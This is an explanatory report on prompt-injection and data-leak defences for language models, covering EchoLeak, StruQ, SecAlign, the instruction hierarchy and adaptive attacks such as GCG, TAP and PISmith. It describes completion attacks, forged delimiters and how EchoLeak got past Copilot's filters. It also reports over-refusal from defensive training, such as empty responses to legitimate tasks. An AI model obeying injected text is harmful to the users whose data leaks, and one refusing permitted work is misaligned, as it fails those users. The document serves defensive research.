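# Building sanitisation into language models against prompt injection and data leaks

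## What does it mean to build sanitisation into a language model?

In ordinary software, sanitisation means cleaning what enters and leaves a program so that hostile input does not run as a command and private data does not escape. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, needs similar protection because it reads text written by strangers and often handles text that its users want to keep private. Developers can put external defences around the model, in the form of filters and permission rules. They can also try to create built-in defences by changing how they train the model, how they design it, or what they do with the numbers it computes while reading.

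One threat is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. The other is data extraction, which means getting a model to reveal private text from its training data or the material it is working on.

### The database precedent

Programs query databases in a language called SQL. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, gives the example of a bank's website that looks up a balance by joining a fixed piece of SQL to whatever name a visitor types into a box. The database receives a single string, with nothing to mark where the developer's words end and the visitor's begin. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database runs that too. This is called SQL injection, and it can let an attacker read or alter the whole database.

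One remedy is to inspect the input and neutralise suspicious characters, but OWASP strongly discourages developers from relying on it. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), the US agencies CISA and the FBI call such cleaning "brittle" and warn that attackers frequently get around it. They recommend the parameterised query instead. The developer writes the complete command in advance, with a placeholder for the name, and passes the name in separately. Because the command is already set when the name arrives, the database treats any SQL an attacker types into the box as a customer name to search for. MySQL, a widely used database system, introduced parameterised queries in 2004.

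So sanitisation in the narrow sense, scrubbing the input, is the weaker of these two remedies. Most researchers would like language models to have something closer to the parameterised query, which would reliably separate instructions the model should follow from text it should only read.

### Why a language model lacks that separation

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token after another. Its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts, determine those predictions. Developers first train a model on a vast body of general text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as well-conducted conversations.

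After that the weights normally stay fixed, and anything specific to one response comes from the context, which is all the text the model receives for that response. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, usually come first, followed by the user's messages. If the model can use other software, the context also includes tool output, such as a web page, search result or email that the software returned.

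Chat applications keep these pieces in separate messages with labelled senders. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, software converts these messages into one sequence of tokens before they reach the model, often adding control tokens to show where a user's or an assistant's turn begins. Formats vary, even between models fine-tuned from the same base. The role markers are tokens too, and a model follows them only as far as fine-tuning has trained it to. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks system instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's, and tool output last. Models learn this ranking in training, whereas databases are built to keep code separate from data.

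A language model keeps little information about a text's origin after its first computing step, which replaces each token with an embedding, a fixed list of numbers. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, point out that a word such as "write" gets the same embedding in a developer's system prompt as in a stranger's web page. In later steps, the model computes further numbers, called activations, by adding together weighted contributions from trusted and untrusted tokens in the context. The model also has information about each token's position, but this does not certify who wrote the token, and an attacker can forge a delimiter. Pant and colleagues prove that no mechanism working solely inside such a design can guarantee perfect protection.

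Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well a model tracks the markers in practice and found that writing style alone had nearly the same internal effect as the label. They used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text wrapped in different role markers, so that the probes could only learn to detect the markers. They then ran an ordinary conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights. The probes scored the model's own reasoning as reasoning at 85% on average, and at 83% with every marker removed.

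That was a single conversation, but the same group found a related pattern across several models. Text written like a user's but labelled as tool output scored under 20% as tool output and registered mostly as user text. This is a problem for security because the attacker controls the style, while the developer controls only the labels.

### An email assistant and four attacks on it

Suppose a company offers an email assistant built on a language model. The assistant can search and read a user's private mail and send messages in the user's name. A stranger with bad intentions then emails the user.

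In a direct injection, the assistant's own user is the attacker and the developer is the victim. For example, the system prompt might forbid bulk mailing, and the user enters text designed to make the assistant send bulk mail anyway.

In an indirect injection, the hostile text arrives in outside content. For example, a mailbox owner asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. A stranger's email enters the context as tool output, and something in it leads the assistant to forward a confidential contract. The stranger needs only the owner's email address, not an account with the company.

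Extraction from context is the leaking of private text in the assistant's context, such as retrieved messages or the system prompt. It often results from an injection, as with the forwarded contract, but it can happen without one. For example, a correspondent might ask a question, and the assistant might reveal more of the owner's mail in its answer than the owner would want.

Extracting training data doesn't require a mailbox. If the company had fine-tuned its model on old customer emails, the weights might store some passages closely enough for the model to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. Anyone able to question the model could then try to extract those passages. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) reports that rare or frequently duplicated text is especially exposed. The survey also stresses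 that protection in one place does not carry over to another. Reducing memorisation doesn't stop an assistant from retrieving documents its user has no right to see, and a password that a developer left in the system prompt remains exposed even under strict retrieval rules.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which means inducing a model to break its safety policies. The two overlap because an injection can jailbreak a model. But an injection can also make an assistant forward a contract to the wrong person. A content policy would not forbid this, since sending attachments is part of the assistant's job. The action is wrong only because the instruction came from the injection rather than the user.

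### From the first examples to EchoLeak

The software developer Simon Willison popularised the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), a blog post he wrote the day after Riley Goodside showed that text submitted for translation could override the instruction to translate it. Developers were building products on OpenAI's GPT-3 by joining their own instructions to their users' text, the same practice that had led to SQL injection. Willison hoped for a similar fix, an interface with separate inputs for instructions and data. A reader replied that one OpenAI model already had separate fields for the two, and that injections through the data field still worked. Four days after the first post, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison admitted that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable answer to prompt injection. In April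 2023 he added a note to the original post saying that separate inputs now looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to achieve on the existing architecture.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text where an application is likely to retrieve it. Until then, most people had pictured an attacker typing prompts directly into the model. They demonstrated the indirect attack against Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion tools. They were particularly concerned about email, because an assistant that both reads and sends messages could spread an injection from inbox to inbox like a computer worm.

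In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the analogy between prompt injection and SQL injection had become a hazard. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that security staff who know the older problem tend to expect an equally clean fix. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database processes commands and data differently. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

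David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, instead compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to limit the damage it can do, and to choose another technology where they cannot accept the remaining risk. He also worries about a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after websites had adopted databases without the protection. A decade of breaches preceded better habits.

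The argument is persuasive about current models, which offer no guaranteed boundary. It leaves open how reliable a learned boundary can become, and a developer might reasonably want one that holds 99.9% of the time even without a guarantee. A model can also be designed to keep the origin of each token instead of discarding it. *ASIDE* (2025) describes an architecture that gives a token one embedding when it belongs to an instruction and a different one when it belongs to data.

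EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, closely resembles the danger to the imagined email assistant. Copilot can read an employee's mail and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who had no insider access, could not query Copilot, and could only send the employee an email. If the employee later asked Copilot a routine work question, Copilot could draw on that email and leak internal information to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything suspicious. The research group Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. The public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists severity scores of 9.3 out of ten from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability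 Database, which did not count effects beyond the vulnerable component.

Copilot had three external defences. A classifier checked incoming text for injections, a filter removed outside links from answers, and browser rules restricted which sites the interface could contact. Aim Labs got past all of them. None of these defences changed the model's tendency to act on text in an email. Built-in defences address that weakness, but EchoLeak does not show whether one would have stopped the attack.

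The risks have since grown with the spread of agents, which are models that carry out tasks through tools. At a security conference in June 2026, the researcher Ariel Fogel said that a successful injection can now set off a chain of real actions, not just spoil an answer (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

### Where a defence can sit

The most direct way to build in sanitisation is through training. The developer can fine-tune the email assistant on examples where a message contains instructions and the right response is to summarise the message and carry on with the owner's request. To reduce leaks from training data, the developer can limit memorisation during training or try to remove particular material from the model afterwards.

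A change of architecture alters the model's design so that each token stays marked with its origin. *ASIDE* does this by applying a fixed rotation to the embedding of every data token, which makes the embedding point in a new direction. The word "forward" in a stranger's email then enters the model as different numbers from the word "forward" in the owner's request. The surrounding software has to know which text is data. This is easy for an email client, because message contents always count as data, but harder when a user pastes a document and a question into the same box.

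A third place to build in a defence is the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads the email. A probe can monitor these numbers and raise an alarm if they resemble those of a model following instructions. The probe is a separate classifier, but it counts as a built-in defence in this report because it needs access to the model's internals. External defences work without that access, for example by scanning the email before the model sees it or requiring the owner's approval before anything is sent.

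### How researchers score a defence

The basic measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack achieves its goal. If researchers send the assistant 200 hostile emails and 10 of them get a private message forwarded, the ASR is 5%. The figure depends heavily on what counts as success, because mentioning the attacker's request in a summary is quite different from carrying it out.

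Testing each case with a single attempt overstates how well a defence works, because real attackers can try again. ASR@k counts a case as lost if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, ASR@10 would be about 18% and ASR@100 about 87%. Real attempts are rarely independent, since some cases withstand every attempt and others fail after a few, so researchers have to measure ASR@k directly rather than calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

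The choice of attack matters even more. A static attack stays the same whatever the defence, while an adaptive attack changes in response to how the defended model behaves. A low success rate for static attacks may mean only that the model was trained on similar ones. Ye and colleagues gave OpenAI models from 2025 access to a file of secrets and had them summarise a web page. A standard injection in the page succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model but one, where it succeeded in 26%. An unfamiliar type of injection succeeded in 56–70% of attempts, without any trial and error against the target.

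A fair report of a test therefore specifies whether the attacker can see the model's weights or only its replies, and how many attempts the test allows. The sender of a hostile email may never see how the victim's assistant reacts, but if the product is on general sale, they can open an account and practise the attack there.

Security scores also mean little without a measure of utility, which is how well the model does its legitimate work, because an assistant that ignores all its mail has an ASR of zero. A subtler failure is over-refusal, in which a model rejects or ignores a legitimate request because it resembles an attack. Such requests are common in email. For example, an owner may tell the assistant to do whatever the travel office asks in its latest message. The instructions in that message are data, but the owner wants the assistant to follow them.

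## How is a model trained to tell instructions from data?

A standard language model's design does not mark which tokens are instructions, so developers have to teach the model the difference through examples. Most of their methods are based on two ideas. One is to put instructions and data in separate channels and train the model to follow only the instruction channel. The other is to rank every source of text by how much the developer trusts it and train the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. Under either approach, the email assistant should not forward a contract just because a stranger's message asks it to. The approaches differ in how they handle harmless requests in untrusted text and users who may themselves be attackers.

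### StruQ and the two channels

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to give language models something like the parameterised query. The application passes the developer's instruction and the untrusted data as separate inputs. Ordinary software, which they call the front end, joins the two in a fixed format, and a specially trained model reads the result.

The format needs a boundary that an attacker cannot forge. Chen and colleagues were particularly concerned about the completion attack, in which the hostile text imitates the end of the model's answer and the start of a new request. This attack succeeded in 96% of cases against an undefended Llama model with 7 billion parameters when it copied the format's real delimiters, compared with 6% for just adding an instruction to the data.

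The front end marks each section with reserved tokens. It then deletes any string in the data that would become one of those tokens. It repeats the deletion until the text stops changing, because removing one marker can join the two halves of another. It also deletes doubled hash marks, which resemble the delimiters of an older format and which the model still sometimes treated as real delimiters.

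Reserved tokens are new to the model, so they have no embeddings yet. StruQ initialises each one with the embedding of the ordinary text it replaces, then adjusts it during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning without this initialisation did not produce usable embeddings, and the model's answers got worse.

A clean boundary does not by itself stop a model from treating a plain sentence inside an email as a command. To train a model to ignore such commands, Chen and colleagues start with a base model, which has been trained on a large amount of text but not yet to follow instructions. They fine-tune it on a public collection of instructions with example answers, where many of the instructions come with data to work on. They leave half of the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they add a second instruction, picked at random from the same collection, to the end of the data. In the last quarter, they add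 it as a completion attack with made-up delimiters. Examples without data always stay unchanged. The target is always the answer to the original instruction, so if the task is to summarise a message and the message ends by asking for a pasta recipe, the model learns to write only the summary.

The legitimate and injected instructions come from the same collection, so the model cannot tell them apart by subject or style and has to rely on where they appear. Chen and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why StruQ outperforms BIPIA, an earlier defence that trained models on purpose-written injections. BIPIA did fairly well on its own test set, but on StruQ's, an attack telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions still succeeded in 54% of cases. BIPIA's training also halved the model's utility score.

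StruQ's own tests used 208 cases in which the injection asked the model to print a particular word. No hand-written attack succeeded in more than 2% of them. GPT-4 judged utility by comparing answers with those of an older model. Utility was unchanged for Llama and fell from 80.0% to 78.7% for a Mistral model. Warnings in the prompt were far less effective. Telling the undefended model to ignore instructions in the data only lowered the completion attack's success from 96% to 83%, and restating the task after the data lowered it to 39%.

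The simulated injections are crude, and StruQ's protection weakened when the attacker searched for better wording. An attacking model that made about 100 queries per case succeeded 9% of the time against the defended Llama and 36% against the defended Mistral. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the model's weights to optimise a string of tokens. It made about 256,000 queries per case and succeeded 58% of the time against Llama and 56% against Mistral.

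StruQ also requires someone to say which text is data. A program can do that when it calls a model, but Chen and colleagues doubt that people typing into a chatbot would want to.

### SecAlign and the answer to avoid

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), the successor to StruQ by the same first author, argues that StruQ's training objective is incomplete because it makes the right answer more likely but doesn't directly make the wrong one less likely. That is enough for an image classifier with ten labels, where raising the probability of one label lowers the others. A language model with a vocabulary of *V* tokens has *V*<sup>*L*</sup> possible responses of length *L*, so a good summary can become much more likely while the probability of the attacker's preferred answer barely changes.

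SecAlign therefore uses preference training, which shows the model both answers. Building an example takes two entries from an instruction collection and no human judgement:

1. Take a task with data, such as summarising a message from an accountant.
2. Pick another instruction at random, such as a question about whether dinosaurs exist, and add it to the message.
3. Record the summary as the preferred response.
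4. Record the answer about dinosaurs as the rejected response.

In 90% of examples the second instruction simply follows the data, and in the rest it takes the form of a completion attack.

Training then minimises the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced for learning from preferences without reinforcement learning:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big), \quad \text{where } r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

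Here *x* is the whole input, including the injection. The preferred response is *y<sub>w</sub>* and the rejected one is *y<sub>l</sub>*. π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to response *y* after reading *x*, and θ is the weights that training adjusts. π<sub>ref</sub> is the same probability from the reference model, a frozen copy made before this training began. *r*(*y*) therefore measures how much more or less likely a response has become since the start. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which is 0.1 in SecAlign, controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference.

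At the start the two models are identical, so *r* is zero for both responses and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training leaves the summary as likely as before and lowers the log-probability of the dinosaur answer by 20. The number inside σ is then 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the loss is about 0.13. Lowering the log-probability by another 20 would reduce the loss by only about 0.11. This flattening is useful because training with a simpler loss that subtracts one log-probability from the other tends to make the model produce incoherent text.

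In an experiment with Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the rejected answer to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300. Chen and colleagues then tested two models whose developers had already trained them to follow instructions. SecAlign stopped every hand-written attack. Under SecAlign, the strongest of three optimised attacks succeeded 1% of the time against Mistral-7B and 8% against Llama 3 8B, compared with 27% and 45% under StruQ. The models' general utility did not fall.

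These results are good, but the test was narrow. The group used the same 208 short cases as the StruQ study and counted an attack as successful only if the response began with one particular word. The utility test used single questions and answers, with no tools or multi-step tasks.

### What SecAlign did to agents

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to the much larger Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on tasks closer to the email assistant's. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and personal tasks that require tools, no injection succeeded, but the model's completion rate fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

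SecAlign always put the simulated injection at the end of the data during training, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the system prompt comes first and the user's request second, so the last instruction is often the user's. A model trained this way returned an empty response when asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment.

The new version, Meta SecAlign, puts 45% of the injections at the beginning of the data and 45% at the end. The remaining 10% are completion attacks, which only make sense at the end. Meta SecAlign also gives untrusted text its own message role, "input", alongside the usual system and user roles. The application decides which text goes in that role, and the group assumes that the surrounding software prevents text from escaping its role.

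SecAlign took its example answers from an old OpenAI model, so training also pulled the defended model towards the OpenAI model's style. Meta SecAlign instead has the undefended model write its own answers. The preferred response is its answer to the task without the injection, and the rejected response is its answer to the injected instruction alone, so it does not need to be secure to produce either. When the stronger GPT-5 wrote the answers instead, attacks in InjecAgent, another test of agents, succeeded 28.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% with the model's own answers.

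Results for Llama 3.3 70B on static attacks:

| Test | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo, ASR | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| WASP web navigation, tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| WASP, ASR for the complete attack | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, ASR | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |

Only this Llama model had higher AgentDojo utility than its undefended version. The gain came from fewer missing or endlessly repeated tool calls, and the group could not establish why. The result for Qwen3.6-27B is more typical, with utility falling from 89.7% to 87.6% and ASR from 26.7% to 2.2%. The training examples contained no agent tasks, so the defence also worked on a kind of task the model had not practised under attack.

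A model trained to ignore instructions in data can still work on such text when the task requires it. When Chen and colleagues asked models to rephrase commands without carrying them out, Meta SecAlign did this correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later defence, adds that the AgentDojo tests repeated the user's request in the context, which is a small external defence. It reports that the strongest adaptive attacks still beat Meta SecAlign more than 95% of the time.

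### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) addressed a broader problem. They wanted to stop attacks from hostile emails and web pages, and also from users who try to override a developer's rules or extract the system prompt. They compared existing models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Their remedy was to rank system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output.

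The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is "aligned", meaning that it fits the goals and rules of the higher-ranked ones. If a developer has set up a chatbot to sell cars, a customer's request that it speak Spanish is aligned. An order to sell a car for one dollar is "misaligned", and a question about fluid dynamics is too, because it has nothing to do with selling cars, even though it breaks no rule. The model should ignore misaligned instructions if it can carry on without them, and otherwise refuse.

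Wallace and colleagues built different training examples for aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and spread them across the ranks. The target was the response to the complete request. For misaligned instructions, the target was the answer the model would have given if it had never seen them. For tasks such as translation and summarising, they built only misaligned examples, because nothing in a text to be translated should change the task.

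In this first version, the group also treated every instruction found through browsing or tools as misaligned. It used reinforcement learning to train another model to write injections into search results, and then trained the defended model to answer as though the injections were absent.

They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with these examples and compared it with a version that had similar training without them. Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63%, with the largest gain against system prompt extraction. It also improved by up to 34% on attacks they had deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. Writing the ranking into the system prompt was much less effective than training on it.

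The training caused some over-refusal. The model more often refused harmless questions about its system prompt, such as whether it had a browser, and harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues designed those tests to expose over-refusal and expected little trouble in ordinary use. They also expected that powerful attacks would still succeed.

### Working through the rule on an email

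OpenAI later added a developer rank between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a dataset for training models on the hierarchy, state the policy as a rule about sets of responses. Let *B*<sub>0</sub> contain every possible response. Go through the roles from the highest rank to the lowest, and let *C<sub>i</sub>* contain the responses that satisfy the instructions of role *i*. Then

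$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of two sets, and ∅ is the empty set. The feasible set, *B<sub>i</sub>*, contains the responses still allowed after role *i*'s instruction is considered. An instruction narrows this set if at least one response can satisfy both it and everything ranked above it; otherwise it has no effect.

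Suppose the email assistant's system prompt forbids sending anything outside the company. The owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and a stranger asks the assistant by email to forward a contract to an outside address.

- **System:** *C*<sub>1</sub> contains every response that sends nothing outside the company. Such responses exist, so they become the feasible set *B*<sub>1</sub>.
- **User:** *C*<sub>2</sub> contains every response with a summary of the morning's mail. Some of these send nothing outside, so *B*<sub>2</sub> contains just those.
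- **Tool:** *C*<sub>3</sub> contains every response that forwards the contract to the stranger. None of them is in *B*<sub>2</sub>, so the request drops out and *B*<sub>3</sub> is the same as *B*<sub>2</sub>.

The assistant writes its summary and the contract stays where it is.

If the stranger's email had asked for Thursday's deadline to come first in the summary, the overlap would not be empty and the assistant would comply under the rule, which seems harmless. But the email could instead ask the assistant to forward the contract to a colleague whose account the attacker controls. The system prompt allows internal mail, and a response can both summarise the morning's messages and forward a file. Read literally, the formula allows this request because it is compatible with the owner's wishes, even though the owner never authorised it.

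OpenAI's wider policy narrows this gap. The first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, sets a default for quoted text, attachments and tool output. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the model must treat instructions found there "as information rather than instructions to follow". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction also has an authority level. Under the default, the assistant would not weigh the email's request at all unless someone with authority had told it to act on the request. Wallace and colleagues had reached the same result for tool output by training the model to ignore every instruction there.

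### Ignoring everything or following what fits

For a stranger's email, the two approaches often call for the same behaviour. They differ when the owner has delegated a decision, as when she told the assistant to follow the travel office's message. A hierarchy can accommodate this because the travel office's authority comes from the owner. StruQ and its successors train the model to ignore the message. *SecPO* explicitly excludes from its definition of the problem cases in which the model should follow instructions in the data because they agree with the user's. The application could move the travel office's message into the user channel, but the model would then trust every line of it.

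The stricter rule is easier to teach and to check because the correct response is the one the model would have given without the injection, and a program can generate any number of examples. A model that follows compatible instructions has to judge which ones are compatible, and an attacker can try to disguise a hostile request as part of the task.

However, the hierarchy suits more kinds of product. StruQ and SecAlign trust only the developer, and an application can submit everything a user writes as data. That guards against a hostile user when the program does one fixed job, but it prevents users from giving instructions. Meta SecAlign takes instructions from users but assumes that they are honest, so it offers no protection against direct injection. A hierarchy aims to let users give instructions without letting them override the developer's. OpenAI regards disallowed content, leaked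 secrets and prompt injection as results of the same failure: the model follows the wrong instruction.

The two lines of work have begun to merge. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models to enforce a five-level instruction hierarchy, using a version of the DPO loss that accounts for how serious a violation is. For instance, overriding a platform's safety rules counts as more serious than breaking a lower-level rule.

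### Measuring the separation

An attack success rate mixes two questions: whether the model confuses data with instructions, and how cleverly the attacker exploits the confusion. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, wanted to measure the first alone. They treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data, and define its separation as

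$$\text{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[D\big(g(s,\, x + d),\; g(s + x,\, d)\big)\right]$$

Here *s* is the task, *d* is the data and *x* is a probe, a short extra instruction. *D* measures how much two distributions of responses differ, and 𝔼 is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. The formula compares the model's responses when the probe is in the data and when it is in the instructions. A model that joins its two inputs into one text would respond the same in both cases and score zero.

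Nobody can compute this directly, because a model has too many possible responses. Zverev and colleagues therefore built a benchmark of 9,160 cases called SEP, for "Should it be Executed or Processed?". Each case includes a probe, a question with a one-word answer that is unlikely to appear in the response otherwise. They call this answer the witness. In one case, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product launch, and the probe asks for the name for a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the response, the model has almost certainly answered the probe.

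Each case is run twice, first with the probe among the instructions and then with it in the data. The score is the share of cases in which the witness is absent from the second run, counting only cases in which it appears in the first. The share of all cases in which the witness appears in the first run is a rough measure of utility.

None of the nine models tested reliably separated instructions from data. Scores ranged from 13.3% for Microsoft's Phi-3 to 73.2% for Google's small Gemma-2B, and GPT-4 got 20.8%. More capable models in the same family tended to do worse, perhaps because they can manage the task and the probe at once. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, although the researchers warn that GPT-4 had helped to write the benchmark. Fine-tuning with DPO raised the average separation score for the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average utility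 fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

Zverev and colleagues concluded that a real solution would probably need a new approach, such as a different architecture. Meta SecAlign's results make the trade-off between security and utility look less severe. Chen and colleagues used six standard techniques to turn the SEP probes into attacks, and Meta SecAlign reduced the attacks' success rate against Llama 3.3 70B from 99.7% to 4.0%. Their measure of utility on the same benchmark fell only from 62.1% to 60.4%.

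They also tested commercial models, with the data arriving as tool output. GPT-5 followed the injected instruction in 52.6% of SEP cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 74.6%, yet attacks on the same models in AgentDojo succeeded only 0.2% and 2.3% of the time. A question about crows is harmless and does not stop the model from doing its task, so a model that follows compatible requests could answer it and still refuse to leak a file. That answer would count as a failure on SEP. A high attack success rate on SEP shows that a model does not strictly separate instructions from data, but it is weak evidence that the model would carry out a damaging instruction.

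SEP's scoring can also mark failed attacks as successful. It searches for the witness as a string of letters, so "cat" counts as present in a response containing "indicate". When Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 outputs by hand for *SecPO*, they found 67 that SEP's method had wrongly marked as successful attacks, and no successful attacks that it had missed. They switched to nine verdicts from three language models and counted an attack as successful only if all nine agreed, which produced no errors on the same outputs. False positives matter most for well-defended models, where they may make up a large share of the few successful attacks recorded. For Qwen3.6-27B with Meta SecAlign's training, the ASR on SEP's static attacks was 6.4% in the *Meta-SecAlign* paper and 2.9% under the stricter scoring in *SecPO*.

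## What does training against an adaptive attacker add?

Meta SecAlign's low attack success rates came from static attacks, and they did not hold against attacks that adapt to the defended model. *SecPO* applied Meta SecAlign's training to two models and attacked each in three adaptive ways, none of which needs the model's weights. Genetic search keeps a population of candidate injections and has a language model write variations on the best ones. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) branches out from promising candidates and drops the weak ones. Each of these two methods could try up to 800 injections per case. PISmith trains a separate attacking model against the defended one. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The trained attacker then had ten tries per case.

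On the SEP benchmark, static attacks succeeded against the defended Llama 3.1 8B in 1.8% of cases, while TAP succeeded in 84.6%, genetic search in 89.1% and PISmith in 95.1%. In AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, genetic search succeeded against the defended Qwen3.6-27B in 78.8% of cases, compared with 81.3% for the undefended model, so the training gave almost no protection against that attack.

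As with StruQ, the simulated injections in Meta SecAlign's training follow a few templates, so an attacker who searches for new wording can find forms the model was not trained on. Collecting real attacks only partly solves this. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that such collections are small enough for a model to overfit, learning the particular patterns in them while staying vulnerable to others.

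Adversarial training replaces the fixed collection of attacks with ones generated against the model itself. Researchers first developed it for image classifiers, where an attacker can adjust pixels by tiny amounts. Text does not allow such small adjustments, so searching for attacks is slower. Chen and colleagues estimate that the fastest methods that use the model's weights take about one GPU-minute per example, or about 320 GPU-hours for one pass through their 19,157 training examples. Much of the recent work tries to speed up the search and make its results useful for training.

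### Simple tasks, changing attacks

OpenAI's IH-Challenge, released in March 2026, trains models on the instruction hierarchy. Each task has a higher-ranked instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that grades the response. The instruction might be to include the word "kiwi", to write valid JSON (a structured data format) or to keep a PIN secret. Some tasks combine two to six such rules. In others, the model must find a detail in a message, such as the last city named, and return it in an exact format.

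Guo and colleagues kept the tasks easy so that a failure would reflect trouble with the hierarchy rather than the task. The tasks also have to stay easy under attack, or the attacker could win by turning a small counting problem into one with thousands of words. They used code graders because a model in training can learn to exploit the mistakes of a language model judge. This ruled out tasks that depend on judgement, including jailbreaks.

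A language model wrote the tasks and graders, along with sample responses that should pass or fail. The group kept only graders that sorted the samples correctly, then reviewed them by hand. Attackers still found gaps in the graders. In one case that Wallace and colleagues describe, the system message forbade Unicode symbols and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grader counted as a violation.

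During training, an attacking model without safety guardrails fills the empty slot. It tries a message on the current version of the defended model, receives the response and the grader's score, and revises the message until its budget runs out. The attacker's weights never change, but its attacks get harder because the defended model keeps improving. The defended model then writes several responses to the final message, and training reinforces the ones that pass.

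A model could do well on the secret-keeping tasks by refusing whenever a password comes up, so some tasks make refusal the wrong answer. For example, the system message might give a password and state that it is not confidential, while the attacker rewrites a harmless request to look forbidden. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But the score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

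They trained GPT-5-Mini on the full set, with these results:

| Test (higher is better) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness, 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 83% | 83% |
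| Chat responses preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The training also helped on tasks that a Python program could not grade. With a safety policy in the system prompt, the share of unsafe responses fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Performance got worse in ordinary conversation, which matters for a product that people mostly use to chat.

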